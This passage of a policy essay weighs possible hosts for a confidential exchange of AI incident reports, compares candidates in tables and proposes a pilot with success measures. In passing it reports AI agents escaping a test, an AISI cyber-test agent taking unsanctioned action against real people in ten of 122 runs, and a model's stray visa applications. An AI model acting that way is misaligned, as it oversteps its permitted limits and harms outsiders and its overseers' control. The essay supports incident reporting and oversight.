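Acceptance by users also conflicts with independence. If the labs could veto changes to the rules, they could stop the intermediary from contacting victims whom a lab had failed to warn, but they might never join if they had no say at all. NASA consults its users but makes the decision itself. That seems the right compromise, though it is easier for an agency that does not depend on those users for money.

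### Accascina's criticism of SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, the former UN official, once filed an ASRS report after accidentally flying through a corner of restricted airspace. In CircleID, he argues that he trusted ASRS because the body receiving reports was "public, non-regulatory and non-commercial". He finds no equivalent in SAFE, the draft exchange for AI incidents. Participating organisations would run it, and the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

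Accascina thinks this matters because whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and what evidence to collect. He compares SAFE with the management of internet names and addresses. A 1998 US government paper, to which he contributed, led to private coordination through a body called ICANN. The US gave up its remaining oversight role only in 2016. He thinks the arrangement took those two decades to gain the international legitimacy its founders had expected to add later.

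His modest remedy is for international bodies to help write the categories, design the tests and distribute the lessons, but with no veto and no access to confidential reports. He also wants organisations from more countries to join before the pilot, because by its end the members will have settled the categories and got used to trusting one another.

ASRS supports only half of this argument. NASA is public and has nothing to sell, but it is an American agency that serves American aviation, so the success of ASRS is little evidence of whether a reporting system needs an international institution. The internet comparison is more relevant to that question, although ICANN kept the internet's address system working throughout the years when other governments questioned its legitimacy. SAFE could probably do useful work for companies without a UN or OECD role, but it would have more trouble persuading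 governments outside the United States to report their own failures.

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a more basic problem in the comments. Pilots report partly to get limited immunity and partly because air traffic controllers can see many of their mistakes anyway. AI labs have neither reason, so Flores asked what SAFE could offer them. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record. A common record would help people who use the reports, but it wouldn't give labs a reason to send them.

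### The candidates

| Feature | ICRC | UN or OECD body | Network of national AI institutes | Industry body | Mediation organisation | New foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted mandate | For war, not AI incidents | For AI policy and evidence | For testing methods, without China | From its own members | Separate consent for each dialogue | None yet |
| Separate from punishment | Yes | Yes, though governments control it | Not fully, as the EU's member is a regulator | Yes | Yes | If its charter says so |
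| No commercial stake | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | If labs do not control it |
| Secure money | Depends on a few large donors | Depends on member governments | Each government funds its own institute | Depends on members' fees | Depends on donors | Only with an endowment |
| Secrecy after staff leave | Yes | Yes | Varies by country | By contract | By contract | By contract |
| Published disclosure rules | Yes, for violations in war | None for this task | None for this task | SAFE has a draft | None for this task | Would have to write them |
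| Useful lessons | Rarely shares them between countries | Strong on distribution | Strong on testing | Strong among members | Limited | Untested |
| Record | Very long | Long, including nuclear reporting | Since 2024 | Since 2025 at the Frontier Model Forum | Long, but in conflicts | None |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | Limited | Moderate | Good | Best | Limited | Would have to hire it |

### Why the ICRC might refuse

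The ICRC's mandate as a neutral intermediary covers the parties to armed conflicts, which do not include a lab whose agent escapes from a test in California. The ICRC does work on military AI, and since 2021 it has called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons. That campaign gives it some expertise, but also commits it to a public position against weapons that some governments want to build.

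A bigger worry is the safety of ICRC staff, which depends on every side in a war trusting the organization's neutrality. If the ICRC held reports on American and Chinese AI systems, a commander might suspect it of knowing about the enemy's drones, or of having passed on information about the commander's own. Even a baseless suspicion could lead the commander to bar ICRC delegates from a prison. Few people at the ICRC would risk that to help technology companies learn from their mistakes.

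The ICRC's legal protection might not cover this work either. The ICRC says states grant it this privilege solely so that it can carry out its mandate, and an AI company's report could fall outside that mandate. The ICRC would then have to defend its privilege in a dispute between a lab and a customer. A judge might interpret the privilege narrowly, and lawyers could later use that ruling to obtain the ICRC's files on detainees.

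It would also be taking on a new task while shrinking. In November 2025 it announced that it would cut its 2026 budget by 17% and eliminate about 2,900 jobs.

If an army's AI system wrongly identified a clinic as a target during a war, the ICRC could raise this privately with the army under its existing mandate. For incidents outside war, it could advise the intermediary on confidentiality policy and perhaps provide a retired delegate for its board.

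### Bodies that governments control

The UN has a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel assesses published evidence and the dialogue is a meeting of governments, so neither can receive a confidential report and call an engineer about it. UN bodies have legal immunities and near-universal membership. But President Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and American labs may hesitate to report their failures to an organisation their own government distrusts.

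The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is closer to the subject. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects published accounts of harm, and it runs a framework under which AI developers submit reports on how they manage risks. Those reports are meant for the public, so the OECD has gained little experience of keeping labs' secrets. Its Nuclear Energy Agency has more experience with confidentiality, since it helps to run the closed reporting system for nuclear plants. China is not a member, so the OECD would be a poor home for a channel meant to include Chinese labs. It could still distribute lessons that another body had de-identified.

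National AI institutes have more of the necessary skill. Ten of them, including those of the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, meet in a network that began in 2024. They completed their first guidance on good testing practice in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by AISI, the British institute. But the network is a forum for comparing methods and has no staff of its own to receive reports. The EU takes part through the AI Office, which can fine labs. China is again absent. Its counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as built to take part in international discussions while fitting into China's domestic politics.

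The institutes would also have their own incidents to report. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later. A body that tests dangerous models is a good source of reports, but it would be awkward for it to judge how urgent its own failures were.

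### Industry bodies and mediators

Industry has the knowledge and can move quickly. SAFE appeared a week after the Open Secure AI Alliance formed. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance at its launch. The alliance also has a position in the industry's main commercial dispute, over open and closed models. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models "foundational to secure AI". Labs that keep their models closed might wonder how such a body would describe their failures, even though the Linux Foundation promises equal treatment and independent governance.

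The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three absent labs want to create a safety standards body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The labs would find it easy to trust, but outsiders would have less reason to. A standards body is also a bad place for a lab to report its own incidents, because it may later have to decide whether that lab meets its standards.

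Private mediators are better at bringing rivals together. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue says it spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on military AI, and that they produced a draft code of conduct. Its AI programme also covers civilian uses, and a separate programme works to prevent accidental escalation between states in cyberspace, according to the Centre's *digital conflict*.

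Labs have accepted this kind of host before. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, at talks led by the Shaikh Group, another mediation organisation. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the talks did not show that Chinese companies would discuss their failures.

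A steady flow of technical reports also needs analysts on call, secure computers and a consistent form, unlike a few private meetings a year. A mediator would be more useful before the channel opens, when labs and governments have to agree on its rules. It might be useful again if two governments disputed whose agent had entered a port.

### A new foundation

A new foundation would start with no track record, staff or money. But its founders could write all the necessary features into its charter, and it would have no older mission to put at risk.

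Switzerland is the more established host. It has granted immunities to the Global Fund and Gavi, two Swiss foundations that pay for medicines and vaccines in poorer countries. Both have governments and private organisations on their boards. An AI foundation could therefore ask for similar treatment without first becoming an intergovernmental organisation, though it would have to persuade Switzerland that incident reports deserve it.

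Officials of the host state should not sit on the foundation's board, because a member of the Swiss government played a part in the ICRC's silence in 1942.

Singapore has an AI institute in the international network and works closely with both Washington and Beijing, and Prime Minister Wong has proposed a pilot for sharing incident reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says expert talks would follow but had no timetable. Singapore's government is likely to want a leading role in any pilot it hosts, and might find it harder than Switzerland to stay out of the foundation's work. On balance, Switzerland looks like the better place to keep the files, while Singapore's pilot could be a good place to agree on categories.

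SAFE could become something close to this foundation if its contributors moved it into a separate legal body, gave public institutions some of the board seats and persuaded the large labs to join. That might be quicker than setting up a new organization.

### A first trial

The trial needs enough labs to hide who sent a report. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories of the September accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Four of them also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members are Amazon and Microsoft. These eight companies have already agreed to some form of cooperation on safety, and the trial could begin once six join.

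A trial should accept only near misses that affected nobody outside the lab. These have no victim who must be warned or could sue, and most fall outside existing reporting laws, so the trial can postpone the hardest legal questions. It would also not overlap with the notification system for AI incidents threatening national security that the United States and China began exploring in September, as described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If a lab found that a reported near miss had affected an outsider after all, it would have to warn that person or organisation within seven days.

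A lab gains little by reporting a near miss that nobody would otherwise have discovered. The trial could make reporting easier by starting with old cases. Each lab would submit two near misses that it had already investigated and fixed, on a form that takes no more than an hour to fill in. The form could borrow from the standard flaw report that *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes for outside researchers. The paper also proposes a central office that would send each report to every company it affects, since researchers now often tell only one. Labs in the trial would benefit in the same way, because each lab that submitted its two cases would receive the checks drawn from the other labs' cases.

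The foundation could open under ordinary Swiss law while it negotiated for immunity. Until it had immunity, it should warn labs that courts could obtain their reports, keep those reports brief and delete them after 60 days unless a court had already asked for them. Courts could still obtain the labs' own copies. Reports to the foundation would not replace anything the labs send to the US government. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself told the government about its model's stray visa applications. A pilot that discouraged such reports would do harm.

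Eighteen months is probably long enough to see whether labs keep reporting after their initial enthusiasm fades. The foundation should publish its targets before it opens, so that nobody can redefine success later. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Each of the six labs reports in at least four of the six quarters | Two or more labs stop reporting for a year |
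| Usefulness | At least one check in ten leads another lab to find and fix a weakness | Fewer than one in thirty does |
| Speed | Urgent checks reach the other labs within seven days | They usually take more than a month |
| Confidentiality | Outsiders cannot tell who sent a report | Any leak of a lab's identity, or guesses well above chance |
| Honesty | An outside reviewer finds most serious near misses in a lab's internal records among its reports | The reviewer finds that a lab sent only trivial ones |
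| Effect on disclosure | Labs keep telling victims and the public as much as before | A lab uses the channel in place of a warning |

The target for usefulness comes from aviation, where recipients told ASRS that about one alert in eleven had led them to act. Some recipients may have acted without replying, so the true figure may be higher.

The foundation could test confidentiality by hiring former lab engineers to read the lessons published from 20 reports and guess which lab sent each one. With six labs, random guessing would get about three right and have only about a 1% chance of getting eight or more, so a score that high would mean that the lessons revealed which labs had sent the reports. Engineers currently at the labs know more and might do better, but asking them to identify their competitors' reports would defeat the purpose of confidentiality.

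The honesty test needs the most cooperation. The reviewer would choose one month at random and compare a lab's internal list of near misses with the reports it had sent. A lab that refused would fail the test, and the foundation would publish that fact without describing any incident. Some labs may decline to join on those terms, and it would be useful to learn that before spending years negotiating a treaty.

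If the trial failed on confidentiality or honesty, the foundation should close and delete its files. If the trial succeeded, the foundation could next accept reports of break-ins, with a duty to warn the victim, and then take on its first government reporter. AISI would be a good choice, since it has already published an account of its own agents' misconduct.
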